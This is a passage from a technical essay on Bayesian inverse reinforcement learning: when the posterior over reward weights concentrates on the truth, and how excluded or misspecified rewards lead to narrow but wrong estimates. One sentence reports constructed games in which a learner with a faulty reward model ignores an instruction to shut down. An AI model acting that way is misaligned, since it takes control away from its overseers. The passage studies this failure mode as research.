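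Besides Schwartz's conditions, these conclusions require a prior density that is continuous and positive at the true value. Suppose the density falls to zero at an aversion of 1 and is positive everywhere else. If the courier's aversion is 1, the posterior is still consistent, because the prior gives every interval around 1 positive probability. But the posterior density still dips to zero at 1, however many trips the observer sees.

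The true parameter must also lie in the interior of the parameter space. If the observer rules out that the courier likes lawns, and the courier is indifferent to them, the true value is zero, which is on the boundary. The posterior then concentrates next to zero in the shape of half a bell curve.

The Fisher information matrix must be nonsingular, meaning that the data carry information about every combination of weights. An observer who knows neither w_time nor w_lawn, and only ever sees the choice between the 5-minute pavement and the 3-minute shortcut, learns only w_lawn − 2·w_time. The prior's influence on the other combinations never disappears. Finally, the likelihood must change smoothly with the weights.

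Even when all the conditions hold, the posterior may need many observations to get close to its limit. The courier with β = 10 and an aversion of 1 meets all the conditions but will most likely take the pavement on each of the first 1,000 trips. If so, the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite, and no normal distribution approximates the posterior well.

### A theorem for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

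*KD-BIRL* (2023) presents what Mandyam, Li and colleagues call the first guarantee of posterior concentration for a Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method. They had medical data in mind, where a single clinician treats few patients but there may be many records from other clinicians whose treatment goals are known. The learner has n demonstrations of a new task and m demonstrations from training tasks whose rewards are known.

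KD-BIRL does not assume the Boltzmann model. It estimates the likelihood from the training tasks:

P(s,a | R) ≈ Σⱼ K( (s,a), (sⱼ,aⱼ) ) × K′( R, Rⱼ ) / Σⱼ K′( R, Rⱼ ).

K and K′ are kernels, functions that are large when their two arguments are close. The method estimates how likely a choice is under a candidate reward R by measuring how many of the training demonstrations made under similar rewards resemble that choice. It then multiplies the prior by the estimates for all n new demonstrations and normalises to get the posterior.

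The theorem assumes that the space of rewards is compact (closed and bounded, for a finite list of numbers) and that the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the true reward R*. As n and m both go to infinity, the posterior probability of the set

{ R : the total difference between P(·|R) and P(·|R*) is below ε }

then tends to 1 for every positive ε. Membership of this set depends only on the behaviour that a reward predicts. The posterior therefore concentrates on the reward equivalence class of R*, and how it spreads its probability within the class is a separate matter.

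The proof treats each equivalence class as a single point. Different classes predict different behaviour by definition, so the true class is identifiable. If the predicted behaviour changes continuously with the reward, compactness ensures that the tests required by Schwartz's theorem exist. The prior's KL condition carries over from rewards to classes, so the theorem implies that the posterior concentrates around the true class.

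Mandyam and colleagues state that the theorem gives no convergence rate. It also doesn't specify how fast m must grow relative to n. The proof first lets m go to infinity, then treats the estimated likelihood as exact. If m is fixed, the estimate keeps some error, and more demonstrations of the new task would only make the learner surer of whichever reward best fits them under the faulty likelihood. The estimate's convergence also requires the likelihood to be twice differentiable and the training rewards to cover the reward space well. The likelihood is not twice differentiable for a person who never makes mistakes, because their choice probabilities jump between 0 and 1 where the best action changes.

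#### The experiments

Mandyam and colleagues compared KD-BIRL with AVRIL, a method from 2021, in every experiment, and also with the 2007 method on small problems. AVRIL uses variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. They ran AVRIL with its ordinary prior and again with an informative prior, a normal distribution whose mean and variance came from the rewards in the training tasks.

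On a 2×2 grid, the true rewards of the four states were 0, 0, 0 and 1. The two training tasks rewarded the first state and the second state instead. KD-BIRL's posterior was the most concentrated around the true rewards, and the 2007 method's posterior was close to them but wider. Neither version of AVRIL had a concentrated posterior in every state, and both posteriors were mostly flat in one state whose true reward was 0.

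KD-BIRL's prior in this experiment was uniform from 0 to 1 for each state, so the true reward is at a corner of the cube of allowed rewards. The prior gives every neighbourhood of that corner positive probability, which is the only condition the concentration theorem places on the prior. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply, because it requires the true reward to be in the cube's interior.

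The method performed poorly when it had to estimate 25 separate rewards on a 5×5 grid. An agent acting on the posterior mean would still have headed for the correct corner, but the estimates for some other states were wrong. For larger problems, Mandyam and colleagues switched to linear rewards with a few features.

They did this in a simulator of sepsis treatment, where 46 measurements describe a patient's state. A neural network compressed the measurements and the treatment into three features, and the learner had training demonstrations for four known sets of weights. They measured the value lost by acting on a reward drawn from the posterior rather than on the true reward. In four settings with different true weights, KD-BIRL lost less than AVRIL, or about as much, when it had fewer than 1,000 demonstrations of the new task. Giving AVRIL the informative prior did not eliminate the difference,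 and its results with that prior varied much more than KD-BIRL's.

Informative priors may still help. The one in this comparison reduced all the training tasks to a single mean and a variance that Mandyam and colleagues describe as large, so it lost the link between rewards and behaviour that KD-BIRL keeps in its likelihood. The methods also approximate the posterior differently. None of the experiments started from a deliberately wrong prior and counted the demonstrations needed to correct it.

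### A theorem for inverse optimization

Inverse optimization is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. A person repeatedly solves an optimization problem, such as planning a delivery round under changing constraints, and an observer infers the weights θ in the person's objective from the decisions. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the best decision, so only their direction matters. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, put the prior on directions, which are points on a sphere.

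The convergence analysis considers two models of noise. In the first, the person decides perfectly, but the record of the decision contains random error. In the second, the person's weights change randomly before each decision, and the person then decides perfectly according to the changed weights. The second model resembles the economists' reading of the Boltzmann model, in which hidden influences make choices look random to an observer.

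Their theorem states that the posterior concentrates on the true direction θ* under four assumptions:

- A1, variation in the situations. For every rival direction, situations in which it leads to a different best decision than θ* must come up with positive probability. Otherwise some rival ties with the truth for ever, and the posterior gathers on a set of directions instead of one.
- A2, informative observations. Different best decisions must produce different distributions of observations. If a courier's log recorded only that a parcel arrived, two couriers with different routes would look the same.
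- A3, regularity at the truth. In almost every situation, the best decision must change continuously with the weights at θ*, and so must the distribution of observations with the decision. The KL divergences near θ* must also have a bound with a finite average over situations. Without this, directions arbitrarily close to θ* could predict quite different behaviour, and prior probability near θ* would not help.
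- A4, prior support. The prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of θ*. If it does not, θ* is an excluded reward.

The proof averages the KL divergence between θ* and a rival over all situations that can occur. This average is positive for every rival, by A1 and A2. It shrinks to zero as the rival approaches θ*, by A3, so every KL neighbourhood of θ* contains an ordinary neighbourhood, which has positive prior probability by A4. Because a sphere is compact, Chan and colleagues can then apply Schwartz's theorem.

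That last step needs a stronger condition than A3. Compactness and identifiability supply the tests only if predicted behaviour changes continuously over the whole sphere, whereas A3 requires continuity only at θ*. Without the stronger condition, the behaviour predicted for directions far from θ* could get arbitrarily close to that predicted for θ*, even though none matches it exactly. In the problems that Chan and colleagues simulate, random variation between situations makes the average behaviour continuous everywhere, so these problems meet the stronger condition.

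#### Coverage and speed

Chan and colleagues tested whether the posterior measures uncertainty accurately. They simulated people with 20 equal weights who solved problems with either linear or quadratic constraints, then checked whether a region with 95% posterior probability contained the true direction. They repeated this 100 times for each of 40 combinations of problem type, noise model, noise level and number of decisions (50 to 1,000). The region contained the true direction in 93% to 99% of repetitions. Chance alone moves a percentage based on 100 repetitions by about two points, so the regions were about as reliable as they should be. Every test used a uniform prior over directions, so the results show good calibration under a neutral prior but not whether data can correct a bad one.

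The regions also shrank with more data. With linear constraints and the lower level of recording error, the typical angle between a posterior draw and the centre of the posterior fell from 43 degrees after 50 decisions to 3.3 degrees after 1,000.

The speed of convergence differs between the two noise models, and the Bernstein–von Mises conditions help explain why. When the noise is in the weights, the likelihood is a smooth function of the weights, and doubling the number of decisions from 500 to 1,000 cut the angle by a factor of 1.40, close to the √2 expected from the theorem. With recording error and linear constraints, the same doubling cut the angle by a factor of 1.78, and going from 100 to 200 decisions cut it by a factor of 1.85. In that model, the best decision is a corner of the feasible region. A small change in the weights either leaves the best decision at the same corner or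 moves it to another, so the likelihood changes in steps.

Learning can be faster in the model with steps, where the uncertainty can fall almost in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. In a smooth model, halving the distance between the truth and a rival cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. In the model with steps, the KL divergence only halves, because the chance that a random problem separates the two also halves.

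### Rates of convergence

A consistency theorem without a rate doesn't limit how long learning can take. A posterior contracts at rate εₙ if nearly all its probability eventually lies within a distance of order εₙ from the truth. For smooth models with finitely many parameters, the rate is 1/√n whatever the prior, provided the Bernstein–von Mises conditions hold.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a corresponding result for linear rewards. The error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Errors in combinations of weights that are hard to estimate from the data count for little in this measure. The paper also proves that no method can beat this rate by more than a logarithmic factor when the person follows the assumed choice model and actions have predictable consequences.

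Their result concerns a single best estimate, with no prior. But when actions have predictable consequences, their estimate is the same as the maximum likelihood estimate, and the posterior centres on that estimate by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. A Bayesian learner whose model and prior meet the theorem's conditions should therefore achieve the same rate for linear rewards. Published rates for the posterior itself are harder to find in inverse reinforcement learning.

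### Infinitely flexible rewards

So far the rewards have had finitely many weights. If the learner instead allows any reward function on a continuous map, no finite list of weights can describe them all, and positive prior probability near the truth is no longer enough for consistency.

Diaconis and Freedman describe an example that David Freedman found in 1963. An observer sees rolls of a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and has to learn the probability of each face. The true probabilities follow a geometric distribution, so each face is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet the posterior converges to a different geometric distribution.

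The problem is that a neighbourhood in this setting restricts the probabilities of only finitely many faces. Suppose a candidate matches the truth almost perfectly on the first 20 faces, but gives all the later faces together a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. A later face comes up about once in 1,000 rolls, and each time the candidate's log-likelihood falls at least 223 nats further below the truth's. The candidate is therefore near the truth in the ordinary sense but not in the KL sense. A prior can place nearly all of its probability around the truth on candidates like this, and a distant candidate with more accurate tail probabilities then ends up with more posterior probability than they do.

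Freedman showed in 1965 that, in a topological sense, most combinations of a prior and a truth are inconsistent in this setting. Kleijn argues that this result shows only that a condition on the prior is missing, not that Bayesian methods are hopeless with infinitely many parameters. Schwartz had already supplied such a condition.

Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to dismiss the 1963 example on the grounds that nobody would use such a prior, so they looked for failures of priors that people had proposed. In one such failure, the observer estimates the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape, using a standard flexible prior for the shape. For some true shapes with three peaks, the estimate settles near a wrong value on one side of the centre about half the time, and equally far off on the other side the rest of the time. The ordinary average of the data would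 have converged to the centre.

Well-meant changes to a prior can also make the posterior inconsistent. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that this can happen when a prior that is consistent for every truth has some of its probability moved to one specific distribution. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies priors for an unknown function of infinitely many yes-or-no features. It finds that the estimates are consistent for every function when the priors on the function's values are normal, but generally inconsistent when they are flat.

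#### Gaussian-process priors

The most common prior for flexible rewards is the Gaussian process. It gives the rewards of any finite set of states a joint normal distribution, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards of nearby states are correlated. With finitely many states, this is a multivariate Gaussian prior on the list of rewards. As long as the kernel does not make any state's reward an exact linear function of the others, every list of rewards is in the prior's support, and Freedman's problem does not arise.

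The Boltzmann model makes Schwartz's condition easier to meet on a continuous state space, because the person still chooses among finitely many actions. If two reward functions differ by at most ε at every state and action, their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). The log-probability of any choice then differs by at most 2βε/(1 − γ), which also bounds the KL divergence between the two choice distributions. The prior therefore meets Schwartz's condition if, for every ε > 0, it gives positive probability to the set of reward functions that are within ε of the true reward everywhere.

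Whether a Gaussian process prior gives positive probability to rewards that are close everywhere to the true one depends on the kernel. The squared-exponential kernel does this for every continuous reward on a bounded map. A linear kernel allows only weighted sums of the features. No continuous function is close everywhere to a reward that jumps at the edge of a lawn. This may not matter for one-off decisions, because a continuous function can be close to the reward everywhere except in a narrow strip along the edge, where few of the choices take place.

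One must still prove separately that the tests exist, because the space of all continuous functions is not compact. The proof usually shows that the prior gives very little probability to extremely rough functions. The lecture notes *Bayesian Statistics* (Szabó and van der Vaart, 2023) include contraction rates for logistic regression with a Gaussian-process prior. This models a person who repeatedly makes one-off choices between two options, when the difference in reward between them is an unknown function of the situation.

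*Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) notes that contraction rates do not depend on the prior with finitely many parameters, but depend on it heavily with infinitely many. In the infinite case, a kernel suited to much smoother rewards than the true one can slow the posterior's convergence at every sample size, even if the posterior is consistent. No fixed number of extra demonstrations then makes up for the loss.

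Data from other tasks may not repair this. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) proves convergence rates for a similar problem, in which a learner estimates Q-values from recorded experience of several related tasks. If each task has some variation of its own, more data from the other tasks may reduce the error by a constant factor, but the data from the target task determine the convergence rate. The learner can fully pool the data only if all the tasks share a single underlying function.

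### Exact and computed posteriors

All these theorems describe the exact posterior. In practice, the learner uses samples or an approximation of it, which can be wrong even when the exact posterior is right.

In their 2007 paper, Ramachandran and Amir sampled from the posterior with an algorithm they call PolicyWalk. It walks over a grid of reward vectors and accepts or rejects each proposed step according to the ratio of the posterior densities, so in the long run it visits each vector in proportion to its posterior probability. They proved that the algorithm gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states N. The proof covers only a uniform prior on a cube, with a reward bound Rmax that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

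Rescaling the rewards afterwards does not change the best policy, so Ramachandran and Amir argue that the bound is not really a restriction. But rescaling does change how reliable the person appears. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/1,000, no two Q-values differ by more than 0.02, so with β = 1 the person picks the better of two actions at most 50.5% of the time. Raising β to compensate undoes the effect of the small bound.

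The proof relies on the log-posterior being close to a concave function, which has a single peak, so that the sampler does not get stuck. It allows a gap of up to 2β·N·Rmax/(1 − γ) between the two, and the bound on the number of steps includes a factor equal to the exponential of twice this gap. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/N, the gap is 20, and this supposedly constant factor is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

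In the gap, N is the number of observed choices, which the proof implicitly limits to the number of states. With ten times as many choices, the gap is 200 and the factor is e⁴⁰⁰. The guarantee for the sampler therefore becomes useless as the data grow, which is when the guarantees for the posterior begin to apply. The proof also treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, so it does not cover the corrected model that later researchers use. The sampler may still work in practice, but the theorem does not rule out failure.

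Chan and colleagues also make approximations. Their sampler treats its random steps on the sphere as symmetric, although they are not quite symmetric. They justify this partly by the consistency theorem, since a concentrated posterior calls for small steps, and a sphere is nearly flat over short distances. For wobbling weights and linear constraints, they replace each set of weights that could explain a decision with one representative. The good coverage suggests that neither approximation caused much error. In the model with recording error, one run on 1,000 decisions with linear constraints took up to 23 hours.

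Variational methods can fail in a different way, because the chosen family of distributions may be unable to match the posterior. For example, it may treat the rewards of different states as independent when the data make them dependent. More computing time does not remove the resulting error. AVRIL's flat estimates on the 2×2 grid may be an example. Mandyam and colleagues gave AVRIL and the 2007 method the same number of demonstrations, and the 2007 method, which samples from the posterior, came close to the true rewards. A learner that remains unsure after plenty of data may therefore have a good prior but a poor approximation of the posterior.

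## When the prior gives the true reward zero probability

The consistency theorems all require the prior to give some probability to the neighbourhood of the true reward. If it gives none, the posterior usually still narrows as data accumulate, but around the wrong weights.

### Why zero stays zero

Let B be any set of reward weights, and let L(w) be the probability of all the observed choices under the weights w. Bayes' rule gives

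P(B | data) = ∫ over w in B of L(w) dP(w) / ∫ over all w of L(w) dP(w).

If P(B) = 0, the numerator adds up likelihoods over a set that carries no prior probability. The result is zero, however well the weights in B explain the choices. Each posterior serves as the prior for the next observation, so the probability of B stays at zero for ever. (The formula breaks down if the denominator is also zero, but this cannot happen in the Boltzmann model with finite β.)

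Enough data can overcome a tiny prior probability, but no amount can overcome a prior probability of zero. In the earlier example of two equally long routes, overcoming a prior of one in a million took about 30 trips. Each further halving of the prior adds ln 2 nats to the log-odds against the truth and requires 1.5 more trips. Another thousand halvings would therefore require 1,500 more trips, and the prior would still be above zero.

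The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1. The name refers to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a Cambridge programme on risk, makes an exception for statements that logic can prove or refute. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, suggested that zero probabilities are "in a sense, unreasonable". He later recommended leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples could not change your mind.

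### Missing points and missing intervals

A continuous prior over weights cannot strictly follow Cromwell's rule, because it gives every individual value probability zero. This is harmless because the observer only needs to estimate the weight closely, and the posterior can concentrate on ever narrower intervals around the true value. Setting the prior density to zero at −3 alone would not change the probability of any interval.

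But removing a whole interval from the prior can keep the estimate away from the true weight. Suppose the observer knows that w_time = −1 and has a uniform prior on w_lawn from −6 to 1, except for a gap between −3.1 and −2.9. The careful courier's weight of −3 is in the middle of the gap. The posterior gives the gap zero probability whatever the courier does, and it concentrates at the gap's edges, so the estimate never gets closer than 0.1 to the true weight.

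The error hardly matters here, because the two edges imply that the courier takes the shortcut on 25% or 29% of trips, and the true figure is 27%. The harm from excluding the true weights depends on how much the best remaining weights differ from them.

### How a prior comes to exclude the truth

Few people deliberately give the truth zero probability. Usually it follows from a choice that looks like a technical detail:

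- **Tight bounds.** The uniform prior on w_lawn from −2 to 2 excludes the careful courier's −3. Scaling both of the courier's weights down to fit the bounds helps only if the observer can raise β to match.
- **Sign constraints.** It seems safe to assume that nobody likes spending time on travel. Transport economists often build this in with a lognormal distribution, which allows only one sign. Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2005), in *Estimation of value of travel-time savings using mixed logit models*, advise against fixed bounds of this kind, because a "wrong" sign can be a sign of bad data or a missing feature.
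- **A coarse grid.** Ramachandran and Amir's sampler moves between the points of a grid. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, likewise use a finite set of candidate weights for a robot arm. Everything between the grid points is a gap. A fine grid does little harm, but with enough data nearly all the probability ends up on one point, which looks like perfect certainty.
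- **Linear rewards only.** The courier who avoids only wet grass was one example. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) includes a test of this kind, in which the true reward contains products of different state variables and the learner's features contain only squares of single variables. The problem disappears if there are finitely many states and each has its own on/off feature, because such features can represent any reward that depends on the state.
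- **An omitted feature.** Leaving a feature out has the same effect as being certain that its weight is zero. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, as most work on linear rewards does.

A feature missing from the list has no weight for evidence to change, unlike a listed feature that the demonstrator neglects. *Robots That Know What to Ask* models neglect by giving each feature its own β. When a feature's β is close to zero, the demonstrations carry no information about its weight, so the weight keeps its prior distribution and later evidence can still change it.

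Simulations by Hess and colleagues show that loosening a sign constraint also has a drawback. They took 4,306 real choice situations from a survey about a Canadian rail corridor and simulated the choices of travellers whose dislike of travel time varied. About 16% of these travellers were indifferent to travel time, and none preferred longer trips. Hess and colleagues then fitted several distributions of the time weight across travellers.

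The 97.5th percentile of the true distribution was about 192 Canadian dollars per hour saved. The lognormal had the correct signs, but its long tail raised this estimate to 590 dollars. A normal distribution, which allows both signs, gave 293 dollars and implied that 12% of travellers liked longer journeys. The best estimate, 187 dollars, came from a flexible distribution whose bounds Hess and colleagues estimated from the data. These are distributions over a population, not priors about one person, but they involve the same trade-off between excluding possible values and spreading probability over implausible ones.

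### Where the posterior goes instead

Some allowed weights still explain the choices better than others. Let KL(w) be the KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and those that w predicts, averaged over the situations the observer sees. For two allowed candidates w₁ and w₂, the expected log-odds after n choices are

prior log-odds + n × [ KL(w₂) − KL(w₁) ].

The posterior odds in favor of the candidate with the smaller divergence grow exponentially with n, even if that candidate explains the data poorly.

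Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which depends on the model, the prior's support and the true distribution of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters and gave rates of convergence. They proved that the posterior concentrates around the allowed distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, under conditions that resemble Schwartz's. The prior must put enough probability near this distribution, and the model must not be too complex.

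Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which positive prior probability near the closest distribution is not enough to make the posterior concentrate there. The Boltzmann model avoids this problem if it has finitely many weights, each within fixed bounds, and finitely many kinds of decision. The average log-likelihood then converges uniformly over the allowed weights, and the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest KL divergence.

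#### Ties

Berk showed that the posterior need not settle when several allowed weights are equally close to the truth. For example, suppose a courier is indifferent to lawns, the two routes take equally long and β = 1, but the observer allows only an aversion of +1 or −1. The courier picks each route half the time, so each trip moves the log-odds between these two values up or down by 1 nat with equal probability.

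The log-odds wander further and further from zero and keep changing sign. Starting from even odds, the observer has a 62% chance of being more than 99% sure of one of the two wrong answers after 100 trips, and a 96% chance after 10,000. With enough trips, the posterior will switch to near-certainty in the other wrong answer, then back again.

#### Narrow and wrong

Without a tie, the posterior becomes narrow and stays narrow. For the careful courier, with w_time known and a uniform prior on w_lawn from −2 to 2, the closest allowed weight is −2, which implies that the courier takes the shortcut half the time instead of the actual 27%. After 1,000 trips, the posterior's typical distance from −2 is 0.004. If the prior had included the true weight, −3, the posterior's standard deviation would be 0.07, so the wrong posterior is about 16 times narrower than the right one.

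In most such cases the closest value lies inside the allowed range, and the posterior looks like an ordinary bell curve. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution, centred on the maximum likelihood estimate of the closest value. However, the posterior's width may misstate the uncertainty even about that value.

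Their example is an observer who estimates the mean of a normal distribution and assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, a region with 95% posterior probability contains the mean in only 49% of repeated data sets. If it is one third, the region contains the mean practically every time. The usual correction, the sandwich formula, uses the actual spread of the data to correct the region's width, but it leaves the centre where it was.

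A learner with a narrow posterior also expects to gain little from further feedback. Ryan Carey constructed games in which, for this reason, a learner with a faulty reward model ignores an instruction to shut down.

### A learner that knows only about time

Suppose a new courier loses 1 unit of reward per minute and 2 per lawn crossing, with β = 1. The learner uses the correct β, but its reward model has only one feature, minutes, with weight v. Its prior on v is Gaussian, so v can be positive or negative.

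At first, every trip offers a choice between the pavement and a shortcut across a lawn that saves one minute. On the shortcut, the courier gains 1 from the saved minute and loses 2 from crossing the lawn, so d = −1, and the courier takes the pavement on σ(1) = 73% of trips. The learner distinguishes the routes only by time, so it predicts that the courier takes the pavement, which is a minute longer, with probability σ(v). This equals 73% if v = +1, so the learner concludes that the courier likes spending time.

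Setting v = +1 predicts the choice probabilities exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, so no test of these choices can reveal the error. A good prior on v doesn't help either, because the data overwhelm it. If the prior has a mean at the true value of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate after 1,000 trips is +0.96.

Hess and colleagues describe the same effect in travel surveys. Commuters may take a slightly longer walk through a scenic park to avoid polluted streets. If the survey records only time and cost, the estimated time weight includes the value of the park and can turn positive. They argue that researchers should allow a positive weight but should not interpret it as a taste for long journeys. In the courier example, a learner that required v to be negative or zero would settle on v = 0, which looks more plausible than +1 but predicts the courier's choices less well.

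#### A mixture of trips

Now suppose that half the trips offer a choice between two pavement routes that differ by a minute. On these trips the courier takes the faster route 73% of the time. The learner has to explain both kinds of trip with one number. Over all trips, the courier picks the longer route exactly half the time (73% when there is a lawn and 27% when there isn't), so the best fit is v = 0, and the learner concludes that the courier is indifferent to time.

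Under this conclusion, the learner predicts 50% for each route on both kinds of trip, but the true probabilities are 73% and 27%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.11 nats per choice. The learner cannot calculate this divergence, because that requires the true probabilities. Checking the overall route frequencies would not reveal the error, since the courier takes the longer route on half the trips, as the learner predicts. The average log-likelihood is also −0.69 nats per choice, exactly what one would expect from a courier who chooses at random.

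The problem becomes visible only when somebody separates the trips with a lawn from those without. The courier picks the longer route on 73% of the first group and 27% of the second. With about twenty trips of each kind, that difference is roughly three standard errors. To make this comparison, the learner needs more than the minutes. It also needs a record of which trips had a lawn, such as the address or a map of the lawns.

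If no such record exists, researchers may still be able to estimate how much could be missing. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the smallest unrecorded influence that would make the observed behaviour look nearly optimal. If a small influence is enough, researchers can trust the recorded data more. The paper notes that the size of an unrecorded influence has a clear meaning only if researchers restrict how it can enter the reward.

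Bobu and colleagues infer β together with the weights. Doing so here would reveal the problem in the mixed case, where the best fit is a courier who chooses at random, but not when every trip offers a lawn. They acknowledge that a robot can sometimes explain a person's behaviour fairly well even when it lacks the feature the person cares about.

Cromwell's rule would have helped with the mixed trips. Suppose the learner had recorded lawns and given the true pair of weights a prior probability of one in a million. The true weights gain 0.11 nats per choice over the best time-only explanation, so the two would be about equally probable after 125 choices. If every trip offered the same kind of shortcut, the true weights would gain nothing, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

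#### The answer depends on the mix

The KL divergence is an average over situations, so the closest reward depends on which situations the observer sees. The table shows the learner's final estimate for different shares of trips with a lawn. The courier's true weight per minute is −1 throughout.

| Trips with a lawn | Inferred weight per minute | Misfit in nats per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 0 |
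| 10% | −0.78 | 0.04 |
| 25% | −0.47 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 75% | +0.47 | 0.08 |
| 100% | +1.00 | 0 |

Two learners who watch the same courier in different districts can therefore become certain of opposite conclusions. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) describes how two studies that fit the same linear regression model to the same variables can estimate different parameters if the true relationship is not linear and the studies cover different ranges. It also notes that a wrong model looks better over a narrow range. In the table, the misfit is zero at both ends, where all trips are of one kind.

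### When the closest reward is good enough to act on

A learner with a wrong model sometimes still gets the right answer. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner can estimate an unknown function correctly from noisy measurements even if it wrongly assumes that the noise is normal. The error is in the noise distribution, which the learner does not need for its decisions.

A wrong reward can also lead to the right decisions. The post *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which summarises work on wrong choice models, uses two standards for whether a learned reward is close enough to the true one. The weaker standard requires both rewards to have the same optimal policies in a given environment, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. If every trip offers a lawn shortcut that saves one minute, v = +1 meets both standards, because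 it makes the pavement the better route and the courier would also rather lose a minute than cross the grass.

Suppose the learner plans the courier's routes on mixed trips and always picks the best one according to its inferred weight. If 10% of trips have a lawn, it always picks the faster route, which is wrong on those trips. The courier loses 1 unit on each of them, or 0.1 per trip on average. If half the trips have a lawn, the learner has no preference, and picking at random loses an average of 0.5 per trip. The closest reward is therefore fairly safe when the omitted feature rarely matters or almost always occurs with a feature the learner knows.

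#### A bound on the loss

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, derived a general bound for learners that see only some of the features. They assume a linear reward with weights w* scaled to length 1. The learner sees A·φ, where the matrix A might, for example, keep some features and delete the rest. The teaching risk is

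ρ = max of w*·v over all v with A·v = 0 and length at most 1.

ρ measures how much the reward can change in directions the learner cannot see. It is 0 if the reward depends only on what the learner sees, and 1 if it depends only on what the learner doesn't see. For the courier with weights −1 on minutes and −2 on lawn, and a learner that sees only minutes, ρ = 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. If the lawn weight were −0.1, ρ would be about 0.1.

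Suppose the learner's policy matches the demonstrator's average features to within ε, as far as it can see them. The difference in true reward is then less than

ε/σ + ρ × D,

where D is the largest possible distance between the average features of any two policies, and σ measures how much A shrinks the differences that remain visible. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they do not affect ρ.

This is a worst-case bound. When every trip has a lawn, matching the courier's average minutes also matches the number of lawn crossings, so the actual loss is zero even though the teaching risk is high. Still, the bound shows that a small omitted weight can cause only limited loss in the environment where the learner matched the demonstrator.

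Haug and colleagues also show that perfect demonstrations can mislead the learner. In their example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells. The learner cannot distinguish this from going left and alternating between the two worst cells. A demonstrator who alternates between the middle cell and its right neighbour earns less, but the learner can then do no worse than alternate between the middle cell and its left neighbour.

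#### New settings

A reward that works where the learner got its data can fail elsewhere. Suppose the learner has seen only trips with a lawn, has settled on v = +1, and then plans routes in a district without lawns. Given two pavement routes that differ by a minute, it always picks the longer one. If the routes range from 5 to 15 minutes, it picks the 15-minute one, which gives the courier 10 units less reward per trip than the 5-minute one. The learner also gets some lawn trips wrong. If crossing the grass saves five minutes, the courier would cross it, but the learner still chooses the pavement.

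*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a guarantee for small errors. If a reward near the true one explains the person's behaviour, the learned reward works about as well under new transition rules as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. If the person's β differs from the assumed value, the loss grows only with the square of the mismatch. The guarantee doesn't cover the time-only learner, because none of its allowed rewards explains the courier's choices both with and without lawns.

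The damage gets worse when the learner has more options to choose from, because it searches for whatever scores highest under the wrong reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this for AI systems trained on people's preferences. It models the learned reward as α × q + (1 − α) × s, where q is an output's true acceptability and s is a feature that happened to correlate with acceptability in the training data. Optimising this reward favours outputs with a high s as well as a high q. In one of the paper's examples, optimisation lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward predicted acceptance well in training.

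Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine somebody who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the person's actions correctly. A learner that infers the goal but gets some details slightly wrong may predict fewer, so choosing between them by accuracy could favour the wrong one.

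## When several rewards explain the behaviour equally well

A wrong reward can predict a person's choices perfectly, even if the prior allows for the true reward and the choice model is correct. The courier in the last example loses 1 unit of reward per minute and 2 per lawn crossing. If every trip offers a lawn shortcut that saves exactly one minute, a courier who loses 2 per minute and 3 per crossing behaves identically. The two rewards are in the same reward equivalence class, a set of reward functions that predict the same observed behaviour. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the right class, but the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of the rewards within it.

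### Prior odds that never change

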